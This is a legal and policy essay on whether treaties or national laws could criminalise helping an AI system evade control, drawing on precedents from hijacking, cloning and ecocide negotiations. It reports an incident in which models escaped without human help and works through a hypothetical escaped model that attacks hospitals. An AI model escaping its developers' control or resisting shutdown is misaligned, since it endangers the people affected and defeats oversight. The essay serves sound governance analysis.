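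The harm was limited, and Booth noted that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. But the number of victims does not seem to determine whether states create a treaty crime. The *Achille Lauro* hijackers killed one person, and states had a treaty within two and a half years.

A more important difference is that the hijackings had human culprits whom governments wanted to catch. In July 2026 no human helped the models escape, so the police would have had nobody to arrest under a treaty against helpers. The proposals that followed were mostly about preventing escapes. Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, compared safeguards to seat belts and air bags, which have to be in place before the car moves. Members of Congress proposed a power to order companies to shut systems down.

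The incident also caused little friction between governments. The *Achille Lauro* affair led to disputes between the United States and Egypt and between the United States and Italy, and each government had to deal with suspects or citizens of other countries. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both headquartered in the United States, and no government had to ask another to hand anyone over.

Public opinion may not push governments towards an agreement on weights, either. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, describe two open letters from the same summer, one calling for controls on the pace of AI development and the other defending the importance of open-weight models. The signatories of the second letter would have reason to oppose any offence that might cover people who publish weights as well as those who steal them.

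A case like the invented one would resemble the *Achille Lauro* much more closely. If hospitals were failing while a known person in another country refused to switch off the servers, and that country had no law to use against that person, governments would face the same kind of gap as in 1985. They could prepare by drafting a treaty in advance. Russia's nuclear draft was already before the General Assembly when the September 11 attacks happened, so delegates did not have to start from nothing.

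## Negotiations that stalled or left the crime out

Governments have also tried and failed to agree on new international crimes. Some proposals never got into a treaty, one became a nonbinding declaration, and others are still under negotiation. In most cases, states agreed that the worst conduct was wrong but disagreed about the conduct closest to it. A treaty against helping AI systems evade control could fail in the same way.

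### Terrorism and drug trafficking at Rome

The International Criminal Court cannot try drug trafficking, although concern about that crime helped lead to the court's creation. In 1989 Trinidad and Tobago asked the UN General Assembly to consider an international court for drug traffickers, who were richer and better armed than the police of many small Caribbean states. The Assembly referred the idea of a permanent criminal court, which had made little progress since the 1950s, to the International Law Commission. The Commission's 1994 draft statute would have let the court try serious offences under a list of existing treaties, including those on drugs, hijacking and hostage-taking.

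By the time the Rome conference opened in June 1998, states had rewritten much of that draft, and support had narrowed to the core crimes. Algeria, India, Sri Lanka and Turkey proposed treating terrorism as a crime against humanity, and Caribbean states still wanted drug trafficking included. Opponents replied that terrorism had no agreed definition, and that drug cases would overwhelm a small court with investigations that national police were better equipped to run. On 17 July the conference adopted the Rome Statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The statute left out both crimes, but the conference recommended that a later review conference consider them.

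In 2009 the Netherlands proposed adding terrorism to the court's jurisdiction, and Trinidad and Tobago again proposed adding drug trafficking. The court's members sent neither proposal to the 2010 review conference in Kampala, which instead agreed on a definition of aggression. India, which never joined the court, told the UN in October 2026 that a planned treaty on crimes against humanity should cover terrorism, according to IANS's *Terrorism should be considered crimes against humanity* (2026).

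Leaving drug trafficking out of the ICC's jurisdiction did limited damage, because a 1988 UN convention already required states to punish traffickers. If the ICC's members refused to add an offence of helping an AI system escape, prosecutors would have no similar treaty to rely on. The objection about police work would also apply to this offence, since the ICC has no police force and tracing copies of a model through rented servers and false names is much like investigating a drug network.

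### The general convention on terrorism

India first proposed a comprehensive convention on terrorism in 1996, according to Herald Globe's *India demands political will for CCIT adoption at UN*. Thirty years later, states are still negotiating it. Article 2 of the draft would make it an offence to unlawfully and intentionally cause death, serious injury or serious damage "by any means" in order to intimidate a population or compel a government or an international organisation to do something.

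The main dispute is over Article 3, which defines whose acts the convention does not cover. A 2013 United Nations report sets out two rival texts from 2002, one from the coordinator of the talks and one from the Organization of the Islamic Conference (OIC), a group of mainly Muslim states.

| Activity left out | Coordinator's text | OIC text | Effect of the OIC's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting in a war | Activities of "armed forces" | Activities of "the parties", including under foreign occupation | More clearly exempts movements fighting an occupation |
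| A military's official duties | If "governed by" other international law | If "in conformity with" international law | Exposes soldiers to terrorism charges if they break international law |

In 2007 the coordinator offered a compromise that kept the 2002 wording. It added that acts outside the convention would remain punishable under other laws, and that the convention would not affect the law of armed conflict. The committee last met in April 2013, when the coordinator, Maria Telalian of Greece, found delegations well disposed but "reluctant to seize the moment".

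Telalian pointed out that much of the disputed article came from the treaties on terrorist bombings and nuclear terrorism, which states had already accepted. States probably found the same words easier to accept there because each treaty concerned one kind of weapon. A government that sympathised with an armed movement could agree to outlaw nuclear attacks without branding the movement's whole campaign as terrorism, but it could not do the same with a convention that covers violence "by any means".

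The talks continue in a working group of the General Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee. The group met twice in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*. Some delegations said indefinite postponement was unjustified, while others thought it was too early to call a negotiating conference. The Assembly then recommended another working group for 2026. That October, India again urged states to adopt the convention soon, according to The New Indian Express' *India pushes early adoption of anti-terror convention, seeks accountability for Pahalgam attack* (2026).

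Even if states adopted the draft, it would not cover the engineer or the sympathiser in the example case, because neither wanted to intimidate a population or compel a government. The draft is also narrower than the nuclear convention, which covers pressure on any person or organisation. A sympathiser who threatened to let the system attack hospitals unless the *company* dropped its shutdown demand would fall outside the draft. Adding AI to the talks would also be difficult. In July 2026, when the UN reviewed its counter-terrorism strategy, states failed to agree on wording about terrorists' use of new technologies, which India's ambassador said included AI and drones.

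### Human cloning

The cloning talks are the closest precedent for a treaty that has to leave research alone. Scientists clone an animal by replacing the nucleus of an egg with one from a body cell. *The global governance of human cloning* explains that the resulting embryo can be used in two ways. In reproductive cloning, doctors would implant it in a woman so it could develop into a baby. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo, hoping to grow tissue for patients. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and many governments wanted to prevent anyone from trying the same with a human.

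In 2001 France and Germany proposed a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. They wanted to leave research cloning for later because they recognised that a ban on both could not win enough support, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*. That December the UN General Assembly set up a committee, which began in February 2002 by hearing from experts on genetics and bioethics.

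The committee never started drafting a treaty because states could not agree on what the treaty should ban. By the autumn of 2003, they had made two rival proposals for the committee's mandate. Costa Rica and 44 other countries, including the United States, wanted to prohibit all human cloning. Belgium and 13 others, including Britain, China and Japan, wanted to prohibit reproductive cloning and let each state ban, suspend or regulate other forms of human cloning.

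Opponents of research cloning could not accept the narrower proposal as a first step. Those who believed that human life begins at fertilisation thought that scientists were creating a human being in order to destroy it, and that a treaty tolerating this was itself wrong. The United States also argued that a narrow ban would be unenforceable, because once laboratories could lawfully make cloned embryos, nobody could reliably prevent someone from implanting one. Nigeria worried that researchers would get the millions of eggs or embryos they needed from poor countries.

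On 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the OIC, asked the Sixth Committee to put off the question for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. According to a United Nations press release, Belgium had sponsored one of the drafts but supported the delay because it thought a vote on either would be divisive. Uganda belonged to the OIC but opposed the delay as a sponsor of the total ban. In December the General Assembly shortened the delay to one year. CBS News reported that Costa Rica had lobbied for a vote on its own text but gave up when it found it lacked the votes.

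The same two camps returned in October 2004 with much the same drafts. In November Italy proposed a declaration instead of a treaty, which averted another close vote. The final text asks states to prohibit human cloning in all its forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. Supporters of a total ban could read that as condemning all cloning, and supporters of research as condemning only the kinds that offend human dignity.

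The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The voting record in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* shows that the two countries that had started the process split, with Germany voting for the declaration and France against. Britain, China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Sweden, which all supported some cloning research, also voted against it. Britain's ambassador complained that the declaration "may sow confusion" about whether such research was acceptable, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

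More than twenty years later there is still no worldwide treaty. *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (2026) describes a broad consensus against reproductive cloning, but only a non-binding declaration that states can interpret as they like. A smaller group of governments, the Council of Europe, had already produced a protocol in 1998 that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another. Its drafters let each country define "human being", so a government could join without first deciding that an embryo was one.

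### How far the cloning parallel holds

The parallel is strongest for the open release of model weights. Hardly anyone defends hosting a system that is attacking hospitals, just as hardly anyone defended cloning babies. But hosting an escaped model is much like using a lawfully published one, since both involve running weights on one's own machines. Governments that think open release is dangerous might refuse a treaty limited to stolen models because they would see it as approving open release. Governments whose companies publish weights would refuse a treaty that also covered published models, so the dispute could block a rule against conduct that both sides condemn.

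AI would be harder to regulate than human cloning in one respect. A cloned embryo cannot become a baby unless someone implants it, so legislators can ban implantation. After someone publishes model weights, there is no equivalent step to ban, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep the system running. The American argument that lawful research would make the forbidden use impossible to police is therefore more convincing for weights than it was for embryos.

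The parallel is weaker for safety research. Many opponents of research cloning thought the research itself was wrong, however useful its results, and no procedure could satisfy those who believed it killed a human being. Few people think it inherently wrong to test whether a model can escape, and those who most fear a loss of control generally want more testing. Drafters would have to distinguish a genuine test from a deliberate release. That is difficult, but they could look for agreed procedures, permission from whoever controls the model, and a working way to shut it down.

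Disagreement over open release also depends more on evidence than the cloning dispute did. That dispute was about the moral status of an embryo, which no experiment could settle. If published models rarely cause serious harm, some critics of open release may change their minds, and so might some defenders after a disaster. But evidence could also divide governments further, because those with strong open models have commercial reasons to resist it.

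Failure to reach an agreement would also matter more for AI than it did for cloning. A country that bans reproductive cloning can enforce the ban in its own clinics, and a cloned child born elsewhere would not endanger its population. A ban on hosting escaped AI systems would protect a country much less if its neighbours had no such law. Governments therefore have a stronger reason to compromise on AI than they had on cloning.

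### Ecocide

In September 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed making ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, a fifth crime under the Rome Statute. They used a definition that a panel of lawyers had drafted in 2021 for the Stop Ecocide Foundation, a campaign group. The statute already covers some environmental damage, but only as a war crime.

The definition covers "unlawful or wanton acts" by a person who knows that the acts are substantially likely to cause severe and either widespread or long-term environmental damage. It differs from the existing core crimes in ways that matter for people who help AI systems. A prosecutor would not have to prove that the damage happened, or that the accused was virtually certain it would happen. The ICC's judges generally require that certainty for a consequence such as death.

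A similar offence for AI could cover a sympathiser who kept the servers running after the system had attacked several hospitals. It would probably not cover a helper who privately estimated a 5% chance of disaster, since few courts would call 5% a substantial likelihood.

The word "wanton" could extend the crime to acts that national law permits. The panel defined it as reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. A judge might have to decide whether a dam or a mine was worth the harm it did. Some lawyers object that criminal courts are poorly suited to weighing harms against benefits, and governments that depend on oil or mining have reason to be wary. If states copied the definition for AI, a judge in a case about a company that lawfully published its model's weights would have to compare the benefits of open access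 with a risk that experts disagree about.

The ICC's members have not adopted the proposal to add ecocide to the court's crimes. Adoption would require the votes of two-thirds of them, or 84 of the current 125, and each state would then have to accept the amendment separately. The court could not try ecocide committed by nationals of a member that had not accepted the amendment, or on that member's territory. Campaigners have had more success with national law. Belgium, for example, created its own offence of ecocide in 2024.

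### The planned convention on crimes against humanity

States have separate treaties on genocide, torture and enforced disappearance, but none devoted to crimes against humanity as a whole. The International Law Commission finished draft articles for such a treaty in 2019. These would require states to make the crimes punishable under their own laws, and to extradite or prosecute suspects found on their territory.

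For several years the draft made almost no progress in the Sixth Committee, which prefers to decide by consensus. According to Human Rights Watch, this practice let a few opponents block every step forward until 2022, when Mexico introduced a resolution and raised the prospect of a vote that would show how few opponents there were. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/122, which set dates for a negotiating conference. Russia let the resolution pass but dissociated itself from it.

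Much of the first preparatory session, held in New York from 19 to 30 January 2026, went to procedure. Within five minutes of the opening, Russia challenged the election of the chair, Declan Smyth of Ireland, according to Just Security's *The Crimes Against Humanity Treaty Advances with First Preparatory Committee*. Choosing the other officers took until 27 January. Ukraine and Slovenia won the two Eastern European places in a secret ballot, with 126 and 112 votes. Russia received 74 of the 83 it needed. The officers matter because they will preside over the session that adopts the conference's rules, including how delegates will decide if they cannot reach consensus.

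Governments had until 30 April to propose changes. Raman (2026), in *Widening the Crime, Narrowing the Machinery*, counted 64 documents from 62 states and other entities. Almost all the amendments to the definition would add prohibited acts, such as forced marriage, the slave trade, starvation and gender apartheid. None of the additions that Raman describes concerns AI. China and Brazil instead targeted the residual category of "other inhumane acts", which a prosecutor would most likely try to use if an AI system had injured patients without killing them.

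Far fewer governments wanted anyone to check whether states were complying. Only Portugal and the five Nordic countries drafted plans for a monitoring body. According to Raman, this is because a longer list of crimes gives a state's own prosecutors more power, while a monitoring body would let outsiders question the state. The UN cybercrime convention has followed a similar pattern. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime reported that it received 72 signatures at its signing ceremony, but that states then deadlocked over its oversight body.

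If Raman is right, governments may find it easier to agree to punish people who help an AI system escape than to let inspectors into their data centres. But an amendment that is easy to file can still make a treaty harder to negotiate. Costa Rica's proposed wider ban on cloning also added to a popular prohibition, and it helped to prevent a treaty. In January Germany and Liechtenstein supported the convention but seemed reluctant to add crimes to it.

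*In Ergänzung zu Rom* (Wetzel, 2026) reports that more than 80 states spoke when the Sixth Committee returned to the subject on 12 and 13 October 2026. About three years remain in the timetable.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12–15 April 2027 | Second preparatory session, which receives the draft articles and amendments as a single text |
| 2028 | First three weeks of the negotiating conference |
| 2029 | Final three weeks, with adoption possible |
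| After adoption | Each state decides whether to join |

The convention would do little about the example case. The draft still requires a state's or organisation's policy to attack civilians, and neither the engineer nor the sympathiser had one. The convention could help if a gang took over the escaped model and used it to kill patients as part of such a policy. Member countries would then have to prosecute or extradite any of the gang's members or knowing accomplices found in their territory.

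### What separated these attempts from the successes

The treaties on hijacking and attacks on ships outlawed acts that ordinary travellers and companies had no reason to commit, so they did not restrict lawful business. A ban on all human cloning, by contrast, would have closed laboratories that Britain and other countries wanted to keep open, and the "wanton" part of the ecocide definition could expose lawful industries to prosecution. An offence of running any dangerous AI model could also reach lawful companies, whereas an offence of running stolen model weights would be more like hijacking.

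The cloning treaty failed even though the Franco-German proposal was narrow from the start. The nuclear terrorism talks had a similar dispute over whether states may lawfully use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and delegates got past it by agreeing that the convention would not address that question. States without nuclear weapons could accept this because it conceded nothing to the states that had them. Opponents of research cloning, however, regarded silence about the research as a concession. The success of a similar clause for open weights would depend on whether their critics were willing to continue the argument about open weights elsewhere.

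The successful treaties also gave governments help they needed from each other. A country whose hijacked airliner landed abroad needed the foreign government to arrest the hijackers, and was willing to promise the same in return. Supporters of a cloning ban could close their own laboratories without such help. Like the airliner's country, the hospital state in the example case needs help from abroad, because only another government can arrest the sympathiser or cut the power to the servers.

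Winning a vote would not secure that help. In 2005 the countries that supported cloning research lost a vote in the General Assembly but could carry on as before. An AI treaty adopted over the objections of the United States or China would leave out one of the countries where most of the leading developers work, and someone there who helped an AI system evade control would face little more risk of prosecution than before.

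## Proposals for a new international offence

Most proposals for new crimes involving AI target people who build dangerous systems or who want to cause mass death. Few would cover someone who copied a finished model, or paid to keep it running, and hoped it would do no harm.

### A treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a group of states led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, require approval for those above 10²², and ban some research, such as work on training powerful models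 outside monitored data centres. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), each state would have to stop people within its jurisdiction from working towards superintelligence.

Article IX of a related draft treaty, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require each state to penalise banned research severely enough to deter it. A note adds that states might explore widening the definition of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth".

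The note does not specify whether the researcher would have to expect people to suffer. Many people who are trying to build superintelligence believe it will benefit humanity, so prosecutors could convict hardly anyone if they had to prove that a researcher expected a disaster. Without that requirement, the crime might cover much of the staff of several large companies. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* offers its text as an illustration, and its drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law."

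Both drafts would largely fail to cover the two people in the example case. Scher and colleagues want people to be able to keep using existing AI services, and the training ban would not stop the sympathiser from running the stolen model in a monitored data centre. The treaty would matter more if the sympathiser hid the hardware, because states would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a facility open to inspectors. A national law that enforced this rule could give police grounds to seize a secret cluster, whatever it was running.

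### Omnicide and postericide

*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* argues for a separate convention on omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity. It describes omnicide as different in kind from genocide and crimes against humanity, and the convention as urgent because new technologies could let many governments and private actors cause human extinction on their own. Since the crime requires intent, it would cover a helper who released a model hoping it would kill everyone, but not the engineer or the sympathiser, who do not intend that outcome.

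The political theorist Catriona McKinnon would also punish recklessness. Her *Endangering Humanity* (2017) proposes a crime of "postericide", which a person would commit through systematic conduct, whether intentional or reckless, that is capable of making humanity nearly extinct. The conduct need not kill anyone, but it must create or worsen a process that could wipe out the species if it continued. A person who kept a runaway AI system supplied with computers might be doing that.

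McKinnon argues that a court would not need an exact probability where the possible loss is massive, its likelihood is significant, and prevention is not too costly. She takes these conditions from the philosopher Henry Shue. The likelihood counts as significant if people understand well how the loss would happen and the conditions for it are building up. Meeting this requirement is a problem for AI, which McKinnon herself lists among the dangers for which there is much less evidence or reliable theory than for climate change.

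Postericide would also have a very high threshold of harm. A helper who estimated a 5% chance of ten million deaths would not be guilty, because that many deaths would leave humanity far from extinction.

### Mass destruction

David Crane, the first chief prosecutor of the Special Court for Sierra Leone, wants a new crime against humanity called "mass destruction". His proposal has nothing to do with runaway AI, but it shows how lawyers try to get a new crime accepted. Lane, Liniova and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Destruction as a Crime Against Humanity*, a paper that Crane advised on, begin with harm that they think existing crimes fail to describe, the destruction of power stations, hospitals and homes in Ukraine and Gaza. They then propose a list of elements:

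- a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, which the accused knew about;
- the destruction or disabling of things civilians need for their survival, dignity or security;
- great suffering or serious injury on a large scale, which the destruction either caused or was intended to cause;
- intent to destroy, or knowledge that destruction was virtually certain; and
- no justification by military necessity.

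In *‘When a state decides it can’t win, it begins to punish civilians’*, Crane described to Shinge three ways to create such a crime: states can write a new convention, states can amend an existing treaty, or a prosecutor can charge the conduct as an "other inhumane act". The Sierra Leone court's appeals judges accepted forced marriage as such an act. Lane and colleagues would prefer a separate crime but concede that amending the Rome Statute is slow and politically difficult.

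Disabled hospitals fit this definition well, so the proposal would describe the harm in the example case better than the current list of crimes does. The engineer and the sympathiser would still escape conviction, because they neither intended the damage nor knew it was virtually certain. Crane also regards AI weapons as tools whose operators must follow the laws of war, but that doesn't help when nobody was directing the system.

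Sheltering an AI system that has harmed nobody cannot be prosecuted under "other inhumane acts", so states would have to create a new offence to cover it. They could do so in the planned convention on crimes against humanity. *Introduction to the Work of the ABILA Study Group* (Sadat, 2026) includes new offences among the possible additions to the convention's text. But any offence added there would normally cover only acts that are part of an attack on civilians.

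### National offences and penalties for companies

*Model Law on Artificial Intelligence and Crime* (Peralta, Velasco and Cassuto, 2025) is the most detailed text on AI and crime, and legislators can copy or adapt it. It was written for EL PACCTO 2.0, an EU programme that supports justice and security in Latin America and the Caribbean. Countries that adopted the same offences would more easily meet the dual criminality requirement when requesting extradition from each other.

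Article 11 of the model law punishes anyone who deliberately hosts an AI system "explicitly designed" to commit one of the listed offences. Article 13 rules out a system's autonomy as an excuse, and Article 14 sets the same punishment for someone who helps with an offence as for the main offender. A country could try offences committed on its territory, by its nationals or against its residents. Investigators could seize servers and "neutralize" an AI system.

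These provisions would give the police useful powers against a gang that built an AI system for hacking. They would not cover the sympathiser, because the model law expressly targets only technologies whose *sole* purpose is crime, and the stolen AI model was built for general use.

Pearce is mainly concerned with companies. He argues that a company that breaks an AI moratorium in one country should not be able to profit from the result in another. He suggests penalties like those in the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of €35 million for banned systems. He would borrow the International Criminal Court's principle of complementarity, which leaves cases to national authorities that deal with them properly, but not the court's jurisdiction.

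Krook's proposals deal more directly with the people around an AI system. He proposes making it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails, and holding users and hired workers strictly liable where a risk is common knowledge. The offence might apply to a helper who stripped the safety training from a stolen model, but probably not to one who ran the model unchanged. Strict liability could apply to a freelancer who believed a forged explanation.

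| Proposal | Main target | Would it reach a helper? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | Developers and researchers | Only one who trained a model, did banned research or hid a large cluster of chips |
| Omnicide | Anyone who intends human extinction | Only one who wanted that result |
| Postericide | Anyone who intentionally or recklessly risks near extinction | Possibly, if the danger was great enough |
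| Mass destruction | Those behind attacks on civilian infrastructure | Only one who intended the damage or was virtually certain of it |
| EL PACCTO model law | Criminals who use or supply AI | Yes, but only if the system was designed for crime |
| Pearce | Companies that break a moratorium | No |
| Krook | Users, hired workers and developers | Some, including a few who did not know what they were doing |

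### Choices in drafting an offence aimed at helpers

A drafter has to decide which systems the offence covers. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to state, but MIRI's limit would be a poor choice here because it would cover models that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, both above the limit. A test based on danger would be harder to apply. The treaty on the book's website defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no court could safely test whether a system meets that definition.

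Drafters could instead let an authority name the system. The book's treaty would let a new international agency pause a training run that showed worrying behaviour, and states could give a court or regulator a similar power to order the shutdown of a running system. The accused would then know which system the law covered. The disadvantage is that nobody could commit the offence until an authority had issued an order.

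The choice of which acts to prohibit matters just as much. An offence could cover copying, hosting, funding and hiding a system, but to punish someone for refusing to hand over a password, the law would first have to impose a duty to hand it over. A general ban on "assisting" an escaped system could make an electricity company liable for supplying its power. The model law sensibly protects hosts who do not know about the illegal activity, and those who promptly remove or block the system once they find out.

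The mental element is the hardest choice. In *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems*, written for a Council of Europe committee, Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024) describe a "negligence dilemma" in which people who deploy AI know that it may go wrong but cannot predict how. The two lawyers reject the excuse that the system acted on its own, since a zoo manager who lets out a tiger cannot plead that tigers are uncontrollable. But they think strict liability for everyone involved would be disproportionate, because society benefits from AI. They suggest that states might limit liability to people who fall below accepted technical standards or fail to take reasonable precautions.

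The tiger comparison fits the engineer, who deliberately let the model out. But a helper offence could require knowledge of a present fact, such as that the developer had not given permission or that a court had ordered a shutdown, rather than depend on what anyone predicted. Prosecutors could prove that knowledge from emails and court papers, and the recklessness gap in the Rome Statute would not matter. Drafters should avoid the presumption in the book's treaty that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, because in a criminal trial it could force the accused to prove their innocence.

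Drafters must also decide whether the offence requires that somebody be hurt. If deaths were a reason for a longer sentence rather than part of the offence, police could act before a disaster.

### Two drafts and the example case

A cautious government might propose a *harm draft*, which would make it an offence to give an AI system the means to evade control by those responsible for it. The offence would apply only if the person intended the system to kill or seriously injure people, or knew that it would, and the system then did so.

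Another government might propose an *order draft* with two offences. The first would be taking a model's weights without permission to keep the model running beyond its developer's control. The second would be running or funding an AI system, or blocking its shutdown, while knowing that a court in the state where it is running has ordered it to be shut down.

| Situation | Harm draft | Order draft |
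|---|---|---|
| The engineer copies the model and nobody is hurt | Not guilty | Guilty of taking the weights |
| The engineer copies the model and thousands die | Not guilty, because the engineer neither intended the deaths nor knew they would follow | Guilty of taking the weights, perhaps with a longer sentence |
| The sympathiser refuses the company's demand | Not guilty | Not guilty of defying an order, because no court has made one |
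| The sympathiser defies a court order and nobody is hurt | Not guilty | Guilty |
| The sympathiser keeps paying, knowing that more patients will die | Guilty if more patients die | Guilty only if the sympathiser also knows of a court order |
| A data-centre company knows nothing about the system | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| A helper believes forged messages approving the transfer | Not guilty | Not guilty |

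The harm draft punishes the helper's own conduct once the system does the harm, which solves the problem of requiring a human to have carried out the attack. But under this draft, both people in the no-harm variant would be acquitted, and the police would have no reason to seize the servers until the system had become deadly.

The order draft would apply earlier if a court acted quickly. In the example case, only the company demanded a shutdown, so the company or the hospital state would have to persuade a court in the server state to issue an order, and then make sure the sympathiser knew of it. If the sympathiser had promised to provide the servers before the engineer took the model, ordinary rules on accomplices might cover the sympathiser even without an order.

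States could adopt both drafts and keep the heaviest sentences for the harm offence. This would still leave a gap if the sympathiser moved the system to a country whose courts would not issue an order. A treaty could close that gap by recognising orders from an international agency, but governments would have to trust the agency with their own companies' systems.

### What counts as control

Critics could fairly ask what "helping an AI system evade control" means. Customers who trick a chatbot into ignoring its instructions weaken the developer's control, as does a court that orders the developer to hand over a copy of the model. If two founders of a bankrupt company both claim the model, it may be unclear who is responsible for controlling it.

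Killean, in *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question*, notes that a new crime of ecocide would not have to meet the requirements of existing crimes, such as an armed conflict or an attack on civilians. A new AI offence would not have to meet them either. But those requirements also make clear what the law forbids, so a new offence needs limits of its own. The order draft sets some by using permission and a court order as its tests instead of the word "control". A dispute over ownership could still make permission uncertain, and the accused should then get the benefit of the doubt.

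### Open release

Developers who publish their weights have a different worry. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to AI models may undermine the safety the restrictions are meant to protect. The offence of taking weights would not affect a publisher who had the right to release them, but if a court later ordered all copies of a model shut down, the offence of defying an order might affect everyone who had downloaded it.

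An exemption for lawfully published models would protect those users, but it would also let people keep running a dangerous published model. If drafters copied the model law's exemption for technology with lawful uses, nearly every general-purpose model would be exempt, including the one the engineer stole. A narrower exemption could depend on how the person got the weights rather than on what the model could be used for. Governments could then use fines or civil orders to stop people from using a published model.

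### Safety testing and whistleblowing

The model law exempts authorised testing, so a company's own staff could let a model try to escape from a sealed environment. Independent researchers might be less protected, because a company could refuse permission to someone likely to find an embarrassing flaw. The order draft would not affect researchers who test a model they lawfully hold, unless they kept it running against a court order.

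An employee who discovers that a company is hiding a dangerous model may need to take evidence. This would usually be messages and test results, which neither draft covers. If the weights were the only proof, the law could allow the employee to give a copy to a regulator without letting the employee start the model on a private server, as the engineer did. Supporters of AI treaties also have a reason to want this protection, because Scher and colleagues count on whistleblowers to help find hidden chips.

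### Use against dissidents and rivals

A government could order the shutdown of an AI system that dissidents use to get around censorship, then accuse anyone who keeps it running of a grave international crime. It could also use the offence to arrest engineers from a rival country's companies. Hamilton (2025) similarly warns that prosecutors could use the proposed definition of ecocide against people who are already marginalised. Scher and colleagues accept that their AI treaty would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think the current course is riskier. *Article IX* suggests that inspectors might monitor the whereabouts of former researchers, a power that an authoritarian government would welcome.

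The order should therefore come from an independent court, set out evidence of a serious danger and be open to appeal. The model law offers less protection, because a police notice issued without a judge's approval can be enough to make a host aware of illegal activity. Other countries should be free to refuse extradition if they think the prosecution is political. A treaty that copied the nuclear terrorism convention's rule against treating the crime as a political offence would weaken that protection. These safeguards would give little protection to people in a country whose courts obey the government, which is a good reason to keep the offence narrow.

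### Companies and states

Prosecuting a single engineer could also let others avoid blame, such as a company that protected its weights poorly or a government that encouraged the company to build the model quickly. Cusato and Jones, in *The ‘imbroglio’ of ecocide*, criticise the ecocide campaign for treating law as a problem-solving tool that stands outside society. Their criticism would apply to a government that created a helper offence but did nothing about the commercial pressures that made the theft dangerous.

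Supporters of the ecocide crime reply that it would put pressure on companies. Mackintosh (2021) argues in *The ICC Should Recognize Ecocide as an International Crime* that managers would have much to lose by appearing in the same dock as a war criminal. That argument is weaker for an offence of helping AI systems evade control, because the accused would often be an outsider or an employee who had defied the managers.

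A more convincing argument is that states can do both. The model law makes companies criminally liable without excusing the individuals involved. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares verification and enforcement measures in eight proposed AI agreements. One of the eight comes from a source that lists up to a hundred policies, so a helper offence could be a small part of a larger treaty.
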